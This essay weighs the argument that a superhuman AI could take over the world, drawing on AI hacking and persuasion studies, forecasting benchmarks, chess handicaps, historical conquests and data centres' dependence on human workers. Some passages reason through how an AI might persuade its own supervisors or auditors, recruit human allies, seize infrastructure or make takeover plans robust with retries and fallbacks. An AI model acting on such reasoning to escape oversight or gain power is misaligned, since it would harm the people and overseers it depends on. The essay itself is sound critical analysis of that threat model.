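Several of the links in the last column come from readers' comments on *Superintelligence 8*. One reader thought intelligence amplification was the most important superpower but not the only sufficient one, since an AI good enough at manipulating people could get them to do the research for it.

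Intelligence amplification is the best answer to the chess objection. Stockfish, a leading chess program, will never learn diplomacy, however well it plays. But a system good enough at AI research could in principle build any skill it lacked, including diplomacy. This answer therefore depends on the feedback loop in AI research, for which the evidence is still incomplete.

The other links are weaker, because each depends on the AI having a use for what it gains. If a trading program makes a billion dollars, the money stays in its owner's account because the program has no plans for it. An AI that did have plans would also have to keep control of the money, which a bank could freeze. The superpowers can build on one another only in a system that meets Carlsmith's conditions of planning and strategic awareness.

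Bostrom also defined the superpowers relative to the other agents around at the time. An AI that is very good at computer security has no hacking superpower if its opponents have AI systems that are just as good at it.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that there is a more basic problem because Bostrom moves between different conceptions of intelligence. Sometimes he means the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks humans can do, and sometimes a quantity measurable on a single scale. The choice makes a large difference to premise 3. If there is a single scale, an AI that becomes more intelligent should improve at security and diplomacy together, but if intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, someone has to show that AI can surpass people at each one.

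Chess programs fit the picture of separate abilities, but current general models fit it less well. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that this one model leads in computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. But even the best models fell short when Epoch AI gave them real tasks from its own office. A single system now has a much wider range of skills than in Deep Blue's time, but those skills still don't all improve together.

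One reader of the Bostrom chapter thought that narrow AI could be dangerous without any of this if it worked inside an accepted institution, such as a national military or a hedge fund. It might disrupt the world so badly that "the AI or its master" could gain wider control. This is more convincing for the master than for the AI, because a program that can only plan battles can't plan how to use a victory to gain wider control.

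### Does the AI have to be good at everything?

A forum post, *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, uses chess to defend the takeover argument. Stockfish is rated about 3,700, and the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Under the standard formula, a player who is d points weaker can expect to score 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game, where a draw counts as half a point. With a gap of 818 points, Carlsen at his peak would score about one point in 112 games, and the post suggests that he would probably get it from two draws. Engine ratings come mostly from games against other engines, so the comparison is rough, but nobody doubts that Stockfish is stronger than any human.

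Yet Stockfish misjudges some positions that a beginner can understand. In the post's example, White has extra pieces, but a wall of pawns blocks them all and Black can shuffle the king back and forth forever, so the game is an obvious draw. Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until its search gets close to the limit of fifty moves without progress, which ends the game.

A commenter explained that this flaw survives because Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it passes a long series of games between versions of the program. Blocked positions like this are rare, and recognising them has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. A powerful AI might have obvious weaknesses for the same reason and could still win despite them.

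The post shows that a system can dominate a contest without understanding it better than humans in every respect. It is less clear that this carries over to a conflict between AI and humanity. A human who wants to exploit Stockfish's blind spot must first reach a blocked position, and Stockfish has usually won long before that. The rules also require both players to keep playing chess. People in conflict with an AI could look for things it does badly and try to shift the conflict to those. For example, if it was excellent online but very bad at repairing cables, they could concentrate on the cables.

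The weakness also has to last. According to the post, an AI that beat humans at everything except ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find fairly easy, would probably be quite capable of taking over the world. OpenAI now reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series, so a human advantage on such puzzles would have lasted only a few years.

### Which threshold matters?

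*Not all capabilities will be created equal* sets its threshold at AI that surpasses the best human groups at real-world strategic action. Stockfish has no ability at all by that measure, so the threshold avoids the objection that chess engines beat humans without gaining power over them. Among people, the post associates the relevant skills with world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen. It describes attempts to build AI systems for those jobs as especially worrying, because the systems could hardly do the work without the dangerous skills.

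In the comments, one reader asked what happens if the human groups also have excellent AI advisers. The standard would then rise as AI improved, and an AI might never reach it, however powerful it became. The author agreed that the standard would rise and that people could in principle stay ahead this way, but doubted that they would, because an AI could copy most of the improvements. Crowdfunding, for example, let people coordinate in new ways, but an AI agent could also use it to raise money.

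Another reader expected early strategic agents to have only a small advantage, and doubted that even the most capable groups of people are very powerful without large resources. The reader did agree that an AI with better strategy than humans and about $10 billion could do "a fair bit of damage". That is probably right, but such damage would fall far short of a takeover. Plenty of companies have very good strategists and more than $10 billion, but none can overrule a large state.

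The author answered that the definition already includes resources. That is consistent, but it makes the threshold less useful to the takeover argument. An agent that meets it already has the means to rival the most capable human organisations, so it has already gone most of the way from skill to power. The threshold is useful for knowing what to watch for, but it doesn't explain how an AI with superhuman skills would get the resources.

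Rob Bensinger of MIRI has proposed two thresholds, one for when the dangerous process has begun and one for when an AI has a decisive strategic advantage. An AI reaches the first when it can do technical work as well as an ordinary engineer in at least one complicated field of real-world science. It reaches the second when it is strong enough to prevent anyone from deploying a competing general AI. Bensinger thinks "superintelligence" is too demanding a test for the first and not demanding enough for the second. An AI that outdoes every individual in nearly every domain might still lose to several billion people working together.

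In software, the best models of 2026 may be close to the lower threshold, but no human or AI is close to the higher one. The United States government has tried hard to slow Chinese AI companies, yet they still release models. This helps show how far technical skill is from the power the argument's conclusion requires.

### Would one agent have all these skills?

Drexler described a future in which AI is superhuman at practically everything and there is still no AI opponent. In his model, "comprehensive AI services", people get superhuman work from many separate products that each do a particular kind of task. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection can keep expanding into new fields. If a city wanted a bridge, for example, one service could propose designs, another could check them for faults and a third could estimate the costs, while people chose between the results.

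An AI can have broad knowledge and great skill without having broad aims. Translation is one of Drexler's examples. A superb AI translator needs to know a lot about the world to handle contracts, jokes and surgical manuals, but it applies that knowledge only to the text it is translating.

Drexler's main point is that very capable AI systems working side by side need not behave as a single agent, although writers on superintelligence have often assumed that they would in effect do so. He argued that even if every member of a group pursues a goal rationally, the group as a whole may not have one. A market full of profitable companies, for instance, has no goal of its own. The systems could still collude against people, but Drexler argued that collusion is fragile and that people can easily disrupt it, for example by having competing systems check one another's work.

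He also thought competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. An army may need a machine to aim an interceptor in a fraction of a second, but its government can usually take an hour to decide whether to start a war. If so, AI could make nearly all the tactical decisions while people kept the ones that matter most for takeover.

Drexler expected AI services to bring many risks, such as giving bad actors more power and making dangerous agents easier to build. He also wrote that the conditions that would prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging needed further study.

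The AI industry has followed this model only in part. Drexler expected developers to build broad abilities by combining focused components, but the leading companies sell one general model for law, programming and biology. A single system therefore has many of the skills that premise 3 requires, which weakens the critics' case against the takeover argument. Drexler's point about goals has held up better. Ten thousand copies of GPT-6 Astra working for different customers are doing different jobs, and having the same skills doesn't give them a common goal.

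### How good is AI at computer security?

The most dramatic results of late 2026 in a strategically valuable domain come from computer security. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which AI models tried to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help. In April, a model had become the first to beat the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy had much stronger protection, and its designers had not planted a way in.

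The institute spent five months on the network, built it with a security firm and had the National Cyber Security Centre review the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Its chief executive had expected the network to hold out for a lot longer than it did:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
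| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and made or repaired some of their own tools, which the institute had not seen before on its simulated networks. Nobody had given them the answer, so this is at least a modest form of the discovery in premise 1.

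The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, so the results don't show what customers can do with the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In an earlier report, the AI Security Institute said its simulations lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. Zero Energy was better secured than those simulations, but it also had no active defenders.

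Tests on real software and hardware give a more mixed picture. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its predecessor on challenges of increasing difficulty:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did far better than its predecessor but still solved nothing in the top category. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra might do better again. Together, the two sets of results are good evidence that AI is becoming formidable in this domain very quickly. They are weaker evidence for premise 3, because the argument needs that premise to compare the AI with skilled people who have their own AI tools and are trying to stop it.

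### How persuasive is AI?

Researchers have compared AI directly with some of the best human persuaders they could find. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 text conversations. In most of them, members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 15 minutes with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

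| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but it did not help them much. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a professional canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and one with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

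The AI's advantage apparently came from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and reply length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did.

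So the AI won by producing far more ordinary arguments, not by discovering ones that no human could think of. That advantage has more to do with automation than with learning. It still counts, because a real AI opponent would have no reason to type slowly. But these experiments are weak evidence that an AI could talk anyone into anything.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

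All those people had agreed to have a conversation with a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion that people hadn't agreed to. They built a chatbot for everyday use, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

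The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a ballot on the question, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift could easily be due to chance.

Velez and colleagues explain the difference mainly by a lack of opportunity. Most people seldom discuss basic income, and 40% of those with the persuasive chatbot never saw the topic mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. But this can't be the whole explanation. If the entire effect came from the 60% who did see it mentioned, the effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.057, less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. Passing remarks seem to persuade people much less than a sustained argument does.

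Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly finds no evidence of superhuman persuasion outside experiments, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency now has access to these models. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks the ability may be hard to turn into real influence. A successful covert campaign would leave little evidence, so finding none proves less than Tadepalli suggests. The eight-week experiment is better support for the same view.

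But public opinion may be the wrong thing to study, because an AI that wanted more freedom might need to persuade only a few people, such as the engineers who supervise it. It would already be talking to them every day, at length and about the relevant subject, so it would have opportunities that the hidden chatbot lacked. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this danger for people whose job is to audit AI systems. But an auditor has professional reasons to be suspicious and colleagues to consult, unlike a volunteer chatting about a policy they have little stake in. The two experiments don't settle how well an AI would persuade an auditor.

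### What about strategy and negotiation?

If *Not all capabilities will be created equal* is right, long-range strategy matters more than either of these domains, because a good strategist can get people to supply the skills it lacks. Strategic skill is also much harder to test.

Games provide some evidence. Older chess programs were strong in chaotic positions and weak in quiet ones that called for long-term planning, but AlphaZero's successors excelled at deep strategic ideas. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played in an anonymous online league for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. It finished in the top 10% of people who had played more than one game, which made it a strong player but not clearly better than the best humans. Diplomacy is also simpler than a real struggle for power, because it has seven players, a fixed map and rules that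 nobody can change during play.

A real-world strategy can take years. If the task lengths METR measured kept doubling at the same pace, they would grow from 27 hours to about 2,000 hours, or a working year, in a little over six doublings, which would take about 22 months. But METR measured tasks with checkable answers, and nobody can check a five-year plan until most of the five years have passed.

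This delay would also make strategy slow to learn. A model can attempt a programming problem a thousand times in an afternoon, but it can't form a thousand governing coalitions and see which ones last. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* considers the possibility that an AI which improved itself very quickly would have to learn about people almost entirely from records, and might therefore never become a superhuman strategist, but finds this implausible. A general learner could study the enormous amount of strategic experience in history, diplomatic archives and company records, but these rarely show what would have happened if somebody had chosen differently, which is what a strategist most needs to know.

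The persuasion experiments are a poor guide to negotiation because the volunteers had nothing to bargain with and faced no consequences for changing their minds. A trade negotiator can make threats, ask for something in return, consult a government or leave the room. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators and politicians might do better against AI than the volunteers did.

Coalition-building, military command and weapons development are even further from what these experiments measured. Weapons development also depends on physical tests as well as calculation. A convincing test in any of these fields would last for months and set an AI against the best human teams, with those teams allowed to use AI too. The security and persuasion results are a good reason to run such tests, but they can't replace them.

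## How far can greater intelligence make up for fewer resources?

An AI that could outplan every general and negotiator would still start with almost no resources of its own. People own the money, factories and weapons, and they make the laws about who may use them. Premise 4 is that the AI's lead would grow until it outweighed these advantages. Whether that is true depends on how readily the AI could turn intelligence into power.

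The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew this distinction in their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so improving its design can't remove them. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, at enormous cost, for reasons other than a shortage of clever engineers.

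*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. It also expects that AI companies could use superintelligence to weaken outside limits, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

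The reply is strongest where the limits are human decisions, because those limits last only as long as people stick to them. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they call their view a prescription as much as a prediction. Their prescription for keeping AI weak is useful, but it isn't evidence that AI couldn't become powerful.

### Where does human power come from?

Katja Grace of AI Impacts compares two imaginary people. Alice is a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob is an average person in 21st-century America who can order drinks from across the ocean. Intelligence produced much of what makes Bob powerful, but very little of that intelligence was his own. Other people made the discoveries, shared them and accumulated them over thousands of years.

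Grace concludes that nobody should expect one somewhat superhuman mind to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them. Someone twice as clever as everyone else would get a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, not technology that is twice as good.

This objection works well against stories about a lone genius in a computer, but less well against an AI with many copies. By Li and Bye's figures, the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run more than 30 million agents at once, about 300 times the staff of the Manhattan Project. Today's agents couldn't replace that staff, but better ones might. An AI also wouldn't start where Alice did, because it can read most of what humanity has written down. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing that knowledge and at coordinating.

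She also describes a case in which one mind is enough. If the best mathematicians can solve problems at difficulty level nine but not level ten, then humanity can't solve level ten either, however many mathematicians it employs. The first AI to do so would be only slightly better than the best human, but it would have overtaken all of humanity at that task. An AI with few copies would therefore need strategic problems to be more like hard theorems, which a single mind can solve, than like the Manhattan Project, which required many people.

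Among people, intelligence seems to bring only moderate power. Grace cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, and observes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. This would be weak evidence about AI if all humans were nearly equal in ability compared with an AI, but Grace doubts that they are, because the gap between mediocre and excellent human performance is often large. A better reason to discount the evidence is that a clever person still has one body and 24 hours in a day, while an AI would also have the advantages of copying and speed.

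Grace also says she knows of no theoretical reason why greater intelligence should win out over greater resources in time. A standard problem in probability, the gambler's ruin, offers one. Suppose an AI and humanity divide 100 units of resources between them and compete for one unit at a time until one side has everything. If the AI starts with k units and wins each contest with probability p, then its chance of ending up with all 100 is:

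(1 − r^k) ÷ (1 − r^100), where r = (1 − p) ÷ p

When p is exactly 50%, the chance is simply k ÷ 100.

| AI's chance of winning each contest | Chance of taking everything, starting with 1 unit | Chance of taking everything, starting with 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 10% |
| 55% | 18% | 87% |
| 60% | 33% | 98% |
| 75% | 67% | Over 99.9% |

A side with a small edge in each contest will almost certainly win if it has enough units to survive some bad luck, but a side with one unit may lose it in the first contest. The model also overstates the AI's chances because it assumes that humanity stakes only one unit at a time, and that the AI's chance of winning a contest doesn't depend on how little it has. If people could force a single contest for everything, an AI with a 55% chance of winning each contest would have at most a 55% chance of winning overall.

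### How much better than humans is it possible to be?

An AI can have an edge only where there is room to improve on human performance. Grace points out that some very complicated tasks may have little room, because further improvement quickly becomes impossible. She expects plenty where thinking time is the bottleneck and where people use clumsy methods. Humans can hold only a few digits in their heads, so it was perhaps predictable that calculators would beat them at arithmetic.

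In a contest, there is nearly always room to be better than an opponent, but being better may create nothing of value. In Grace's example, incredible virtual prosecutors face incredible virtual defence lawyers and "everything is as it was". That is reassuring only if both sides have the virtual lawyers, because only an advantage over the opponent matters in a takeover.

In a talk based on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the limits on human ability into computational, intrinsic and knowledge limits. His examples are chess, writing and medical research. A faster computer helps enormously at chess, but it can't supply the results of a medical trial that nobody has run. He argues that most tasks aren't like chess.

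On this basis, he and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. AI Futures Project agrees that every field has some limit but sees no reason to put it at the human level. It suggests that an observer in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters", a small group who did better, and others found ways to combine many people's forecasts that did better still.

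Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never thought human ability was fixed by biology. Better polls and better tools, including AI, improve human forecasting too. They claim that forecasting needs relatively little computation, so a trained team with simple tools can get almost all the useful information out of the available data.

So far the forecasting evidence is consistent with both views. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) compared a team of the best AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions about events in early 2026. A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the bots were less accurate. The bot team scored −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

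In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts in the comparison came from a single exercise in 2024. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the benchmark's prediction-market questions, where forecasters could see the market's price. After allowing for the number of tests, it found that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had reliably beaten that price by August.

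AI has therefore caught up with excellent human forecasters very quickly but has not clearly passed them. If it stays near their level for the next few years while it improves at everything else, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about forecasting.

Limits on forecasting might still be poor evidence of limits on other abilities. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* agrees that forecasting has almost no room for improvement, but considers it an exception. It compares doubting superintelligence because AI can't beat humans at forecasting to doubting it because AI can't beat them at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. But forecasting, unlike Candy Land, matters a great deal to anyone planning to take over a country, so a limit on it would constrain an AI's strategy even if its engineering had no such limit.

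The evidence against the persuasion prediction is stronger, since the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' study raised more in donations than professional canvassers did. Its lead in persuasion came largely from speed, as a chess program's does. But people had only a £1 bonus to give away, and giving to charity is a very mild way of acting against one's self-interest.

### What can no amount of intelligence predict?

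Some limits on what intelligence can achieve are mathematical. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, question the assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded. They imagine a mind that has unlimited computing power but must obey the laws of physics. Such a mind could not make long-range predictions about chaotic systems, in which tiny initial differences grow into large ones.

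For example, Heninger (2023) calculated in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces, it has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. An initial error the size of an atom, roughly a ten-billionth of a metre, has then become about two centimetres, the size of a bumper, so nobody can predict where the ball will go next.

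Because the error in predicting the ball's path grows fivefold with each bounce, an observer who measured the ball a thousand times more precisely could predict only about four more bounces (ln 1,000 ÷ ln 5). If politics or war works like this, an AI far better informed than any government might predict events only slightly further ahead.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman centre their 2022 case against takeover, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, on the argument that extra intelligence becomes less valuable as plans get longer. Sophisticated weather models beat simple rules of thumb by a wide margin over a few days, but the advantage disappears over longer periods. They expect the same of corporate and political strategy, so they think an AI engineer would easily outdo a human one, but an AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage, if any.

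They support this with the average scores of Swedish men in army cognitive tests:

| Occupation | Standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|
| Heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Doctors | 1.2 |

Barak and Edelman reason that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of people, about three standard deviations above average. But the table shows only who gets each job. Voters choose politicians for many reasons besides competence, while medical schools select directly on exam results. The heads of large firms score higher than the heads of small ones, which suggests that intelligence is somewhat useful to a chief executive.

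The best reply to all these arguments is that a planner can often do without predictions. A commenter on the forum version of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* pointed out that the more an agent can control events, the less it needs to forecast them. A pinball player waits for the ball to come down and hits it again, rather than calculating 12 bounces ahead. In the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, another commenter expected a capable AI to choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable things. For example, a general who can't predict the weather can build an army that fights in any weather. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* concludes that chaos would limit an AI but not stop it from outsmarting humanity.

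This reply refutes the strong claim that an AI must fail because the world is chaotic. It is less effective against Barak and Edelman, who argue only that long-range planning won't give AI much of an advantage. An AI that succeeds by reacting quickly relies on short-range skills, and people could get those skills from AI tools that have no long-term goals.

### How reliable would a long plan be?

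Suppose a plan has ten steps that must all succeed. If each step is 90% likely to work and the steps are independent, the whole plan works 0.9^10 = 35% of the time. At 99% a step, it works 90% of the time. A planner that is only slightly more reliable than people at each step may therefore be able to do things that they can't.

A planner can also become more reliable by retrying failed steps. If each attempt at a step has a 90% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, then a single retry cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 1%. With that retry, the planner is as reliable on each step as one that succeeds 99% of the time on the first attempt.

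| Plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Ten steps at 90%, one try each | 35% |
| Ten steps at 99%, one try each | 90% |
| Ten steps at 90%, with one independent retry for each | 90% |
| The same, but half of all first failures have a cause that would make the retry fail too | 57% |
| The same, but a failed first try has an even chance of exposing the plan and ending it | 57% |
| Three independent plans, each with ten steps at 90% | 72% |
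| Ten steps at 90% that all depend on one fact, so they succeed or fail together | 90% |

A plan whose ten steps all depend on the same fact, such as whether a certain general will take a bribe, is much more likely to work than a plan with ten independent steps. But if that fact is false, every retry and every fallback plan that relies on it will fail too.

Greater intelligence can help an AI make each step of a plan more likely to work, find a plan with fewer steps, or prepare better fallbacks. Even a plan with only five steps, all of which must work, has just a 59% chance of success if each step independently has a 90% chance. Fallbacks matter most where chaos keeps a step's odds at 90% however clever the planner is. An AI could try a new battery design a thousand times at little risk, but if it tried to seize a power grid and failed, people might shut it down before it could try again.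 Its superiority in research would therefore be weak evidence that it would win an open conflict.

### How much material can a better chess player give up?

Chess offers a direct way to measure skill against resources, because a strong player can start without some of the pieces. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped develop the chess engine Komodo, estimated how much stronger a player has to be to give up a knight and still have an even game. His figures for human players are for fairly quick games:

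| Player without the knight | Evenly matched opponent | Difference in rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1,800 | 600 |
| 1,800 | 1,400 | 400 |
| 1,400 | 1,100 | 300 |
| 1,100 | 900 | 200 |

He thought a knight was worth about 1,000 rating points against an opponent rated roughly 2,400, the level of an international master. An extra knight is therefore worth far more to a strong player than to a beginner, who will probably lose it within a few moves. Superhuman engines fit this pattern. In 2020 Komodo, an engine far stronger than any human, played a rapid match without one of its knights against the grandmaster David Smerdon and lost 5–1.

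Engines have since become better at playing with fewer pieces. Komodo usually played as if its opponent were about as good as itself. Leela Chess Zero's developers trained versions of that engine to play against weaker opponents, so they avoid exchanges and keep the position complicated. In games lasting a few minutes, these versions have beaten grandmasters after starting without a knight, and strong amateurs after starting without a queen. People do much better against them in longer games, because they have time to spot the traps.

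These results support a moderate version of premise 4. Superior skill can overcome a large disadvantage, especially when the other side is careless or hurried, but even a perfect player with only a king can't beat someone who has a queen and knows the basic checkmate. Chess also omits an advantage for each side in a real conflict: an AI could earn money and buy more resources, and humanity could refuse to play by the rules.

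### What do the Spanish conquests show?

In some historical conquests, the side that seemed weaker at the start gained resources as it went along. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) discusses three examples. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque took several of the most important ports on the Indian Ocean within a few years, with a small Portuguese fleet.

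Kokotajlo argued that these men had better technology than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better, and that much of the rest of their advantage came from experience and cunning. If he is right, an AI might take over a region of the world without miraculous inventions, even if it started with a tiny share of the region's resources.

Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) stresses that disease and divisions among the native peoples helped forces of a few hundred Spaniards defeat the Aztec and Inca empires. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac and much of the population. Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities hostile to the Aztecs joined the final siege, so most of the army that took the city was Indigenous. Pizarro arrived just after a civil war over the Inca succession, which an epidemic may have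 started by killing the previous emperor. Even with these advantages for the Spanish, an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

Disease can't explain Afonso's victories, because people around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to European diseases. But he too had local help at Goa, and he failed to take Aden. The Portuguese controlled ports and sea routes but never conquered the interior of India.

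Selection also skews the historical examples, because few people write about the expeditions that went badly. Pánfilo de Narváez, for example, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived.

The allies matter most for the takeover argument. Cortés made up for his lack of soldiers by recruiting other people's. An AI might likewise play companies or governments against one another, and the conquests are a real precedent for that. They are a much weaker precedent for an AI facing all of humanity at once, because it would have no one like the Tlaxcalans to recruit. The conquerors were also humans who could feed themselves, and they could get more men, horses and steel from societies across the sea that their opponents couldn't reach.

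### Are other species or corporations a better comparison?

Humans dominate other animals far more thoroughly than Spain ever dominated the Americas. But Grace points out that intelligence doesn't reliably produce dominance among species. Elephants are much cleverer than gnats but don't rule them or have obviously more control over their surroundings. Humans are therefore the only clear example of a species that dominates others through intelligence.

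Barak and Edelman compare human dominance to a threshold in computing. Very simple machines can do only certain calculations, but past a certain point any machine can in principle do whatever another can, given enough time and memory. In their view, humans crossed a similar threshold with language. Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he could build on more of other people's work, not because he was cleverer. Treating AI as the next step after chimpanzees and humans assumes a second threshold that humanity can't cross by adding people and computers, and nobody has shown that one exists.

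A much more capable opponent doesn't necessarily need a plan to defeat a weaker one. Humans drove many large animals to extinction through hunting and farming, without any such plan, so a big enough difference in speed and accumulated knowledge can be fatal by itself. The animals that people have failed to control, such as mosquitoes, are tiny, numerous and quick to breed. In these ways humanity is much more like elephants, while an AI that can copy itself is more like mosquitoes. Unlike elephants, though, humans would have designed their opponent, and they may control the resources it needs and learn to use its weapons. The extinctions show that a less capable species can lose control of its future, but not how large the gap must be when the weaker side built the stronger one and can copy its tools.

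Corporations are closer to an AI in some ways. They pursue goals that don't match everyone else's, they seek power, and they do things that no individual could. Grace substituted corporations for AI in the standard argument for extinction risk and found that most of it still applied, although few people expect corporations to end civilisation. She concludes that anyone making the argument has to say what makes AI different.

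A corporation consists of people, who can resign, go to the police or refuse an order. They think at human speed, and the corporation can't copy its best employee a million times. An AI-run organisation might not have these limitations, so the harmlessness of most corporations is only weak evidence that AI would be harmless too.

The record of corporations isn't entirely comforting either. The English East India Company began as a group of merchants in 1600, and two centuries later it had a private army larger than Britain's and was taking over much of India. Most of its soldiers were Indian, so it too depended on the people it ruled. After many of those soldiers rebelled in 1857, the British government took over the company's territories and army. Parliament could do this because the company's directors lived in Britain and obeyed its laws, but an AI that controlled its own army would not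 need to obey them.

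## Could an AI take control while it still depends on people?

An AI that tried to take control today would depend on the people it was trying to rule, as the East India Company did. People mine the metals in its chips, run the power stations and replace the servers that fail. If they all stopped work, the AI would soon stop too. This dependence prevents some kinds of takeover for now, but perhaps not all, since human rulers have always depended on other people's work.

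### What does one data centre need from people?

The first data centre in OpenAI's Stargate project is in Abilene, Texas. According to *OpenAI, Oracle Show Off First Stargate Data Center in Texas*, it will use about 900 megawatts of electricity to run eight buildings with hundreds of thousands of AI processors. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* reports that the power comes from on-site gas turbines and the regional grid, which includes local wind farms.

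The finished site will need few workers. Construction Owners' *Stargate AI Data Center Nears Completion in Abilene* reports about 300 permanent jobs, while OpenAI's partner Oracle projects nearly 1,700. The workers include data centre technicians, turbine operators and maintenance staff, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025).

Building it takes far more labour, with about 6,000 construction workers on the site each day. The Washington think tank CSIS estimates in *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* that each megawatt of new data centre capacity takes about 5 person-years of skilled work, and each megawatt of new generating capacity takes another 6. For 900 megawatts, the total is about 9,900 person-years if all the electricity comes from new plants. These workers are also slow to replace, because an apprenticeship takes four to five years and experienced workers pass on much of what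 they know about faults and hazards informally.

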